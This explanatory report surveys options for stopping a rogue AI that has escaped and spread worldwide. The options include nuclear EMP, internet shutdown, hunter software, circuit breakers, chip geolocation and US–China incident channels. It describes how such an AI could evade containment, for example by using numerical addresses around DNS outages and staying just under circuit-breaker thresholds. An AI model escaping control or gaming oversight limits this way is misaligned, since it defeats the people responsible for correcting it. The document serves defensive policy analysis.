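*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. Vermeer assumes that the AI could survive without people to maintain its machines and threatened so many lives that governments would accept enormous damage to stop it. Vermeer then examines three measures that might have global reach without long negotiations.

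One way to stop AI copies abroad would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take roughly 150 explosions. Data centers might still survive, since a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold. The pulses would probably wreck power grids that people depend on, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

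Another option is to shut down the internet. Authorities might target the root servers for the internet's address directory, because nine of the 12 organizations that run them are headquartered in the United States. But most lookups would keep working for about a day because other computers keep copies of the directory, and an AI could use numerical addresses without looking anything up. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, as well as hundreds of undersea cables, satellite links and private connections.

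Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. The copies would keep running on their machines, and people would have to coordinate the search for them without the internet. Hospitals, banks and power companies would meanwhile lose connections they rely on.

The remaining option is to use other software against the AI. One kind would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the copies need, and another would find and delete the copies. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more promising but highly speculative. A program capable of defeating the rogue AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too.

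Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable. This is consistent with Barnett's point about concentrated chips, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data center. Vermeer thinks local power cuts would probably be better than a pulse where authorities can identify the sites. The conclusion applies mainly to copies scattered over unidentified machines, which is also where Barnett expects control to fail.

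### Agreeing on a plan beforehand

A plan made in advance could shorten the decision stage more than any other. Governments brought back the UN sanctions on Iran in 30 days because they had agreed on the procedure ten years earlier. A plan for AI could name the officials authorized to order a shutdown, the evidence they need and the people to call at each cloud company.

Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, modeled on the rules that halt trading when stock prices plunge. A cloud company might, for example, pause a group of agents that suddenly began renting servers much faster than normal. These rules save time because nobody has to meet first. They work less well against an AI trying to avoid them, since it could learn the limit and stay just below it. For that case, Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly severe steps, which officials would authorize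 one at a time.

Players in the 2025 RAND exercise thought the United States had neither a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems nor the means to carry one out. China added AI security to its National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025, and in September a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines with four severity levels for generative AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues still consider China's preparations for catastrophic risks underdeveloped, because existing rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems.

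National plans cover only part of the problem. Gruetzemacher notes that stopping an AI that has established itself in several countries would require governments either to coordinate or to violate other states' sovereignty. Vermeer argues that governments that had already coordinated could respond with many local shutdowns, but a government acting alone in a crisis would not have time to arrange them.

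### Checking where chips are

Location checks could help authorities find hidden hardware. In one common design, a computer at a known site sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but no one can make the signal travel faster than light. Repeating the check from several places can narrow down the location.

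The check shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is running. An investigator could learn from it that 500 chips sold to a company in Malaysia were now somewhere else, but would still have to find the building and get someone to inspect it. The check also wouldn't reveal an AI running on rented chips that were where they were supposed to be.

Barnett wants the checks to run all the time and resist tampering, with chips that stop working if they can't prove where they are. Otherwise, anyone hiding chips could turn the checks off. As of 2026, he says governments could require this for the next generation of chips, so it would miss those already in use, including the hundreds of thousands smuggled into China. He also suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies instead, which would keep more chips where authorities can find them.

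### Direct lines between governments

Players in all four runs of the RAND exercise wanted a private channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI, set up before a crisis. The two governments have since agreed to create an official one. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced an agreement in principle five days later and that China confirmed it the next day. They may have agreed so quickly because the proposal left out chip export controls and committed neither side to much.

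They have been slower to announce details. On November 10 Bessent said the channel would let the two countries alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Players in the RAND exercise faced much the same uncertainty.

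Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, and Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement might reduce the risk of a hasty military response to an incident, but it doesn't help anyone find or switch off escaped copies.

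On November 9, six other countries and ten companies made a broader but looser promise by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes sharing alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web. The call has no deadlines, and the United States, China and Google did not sign it. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, so the alerts might not reach some of the companies best placed to act on them.

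On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Even if they met that deadline, many countries would probably have to pass laws before their officials could order a data center to shut down an AI at another government's request.
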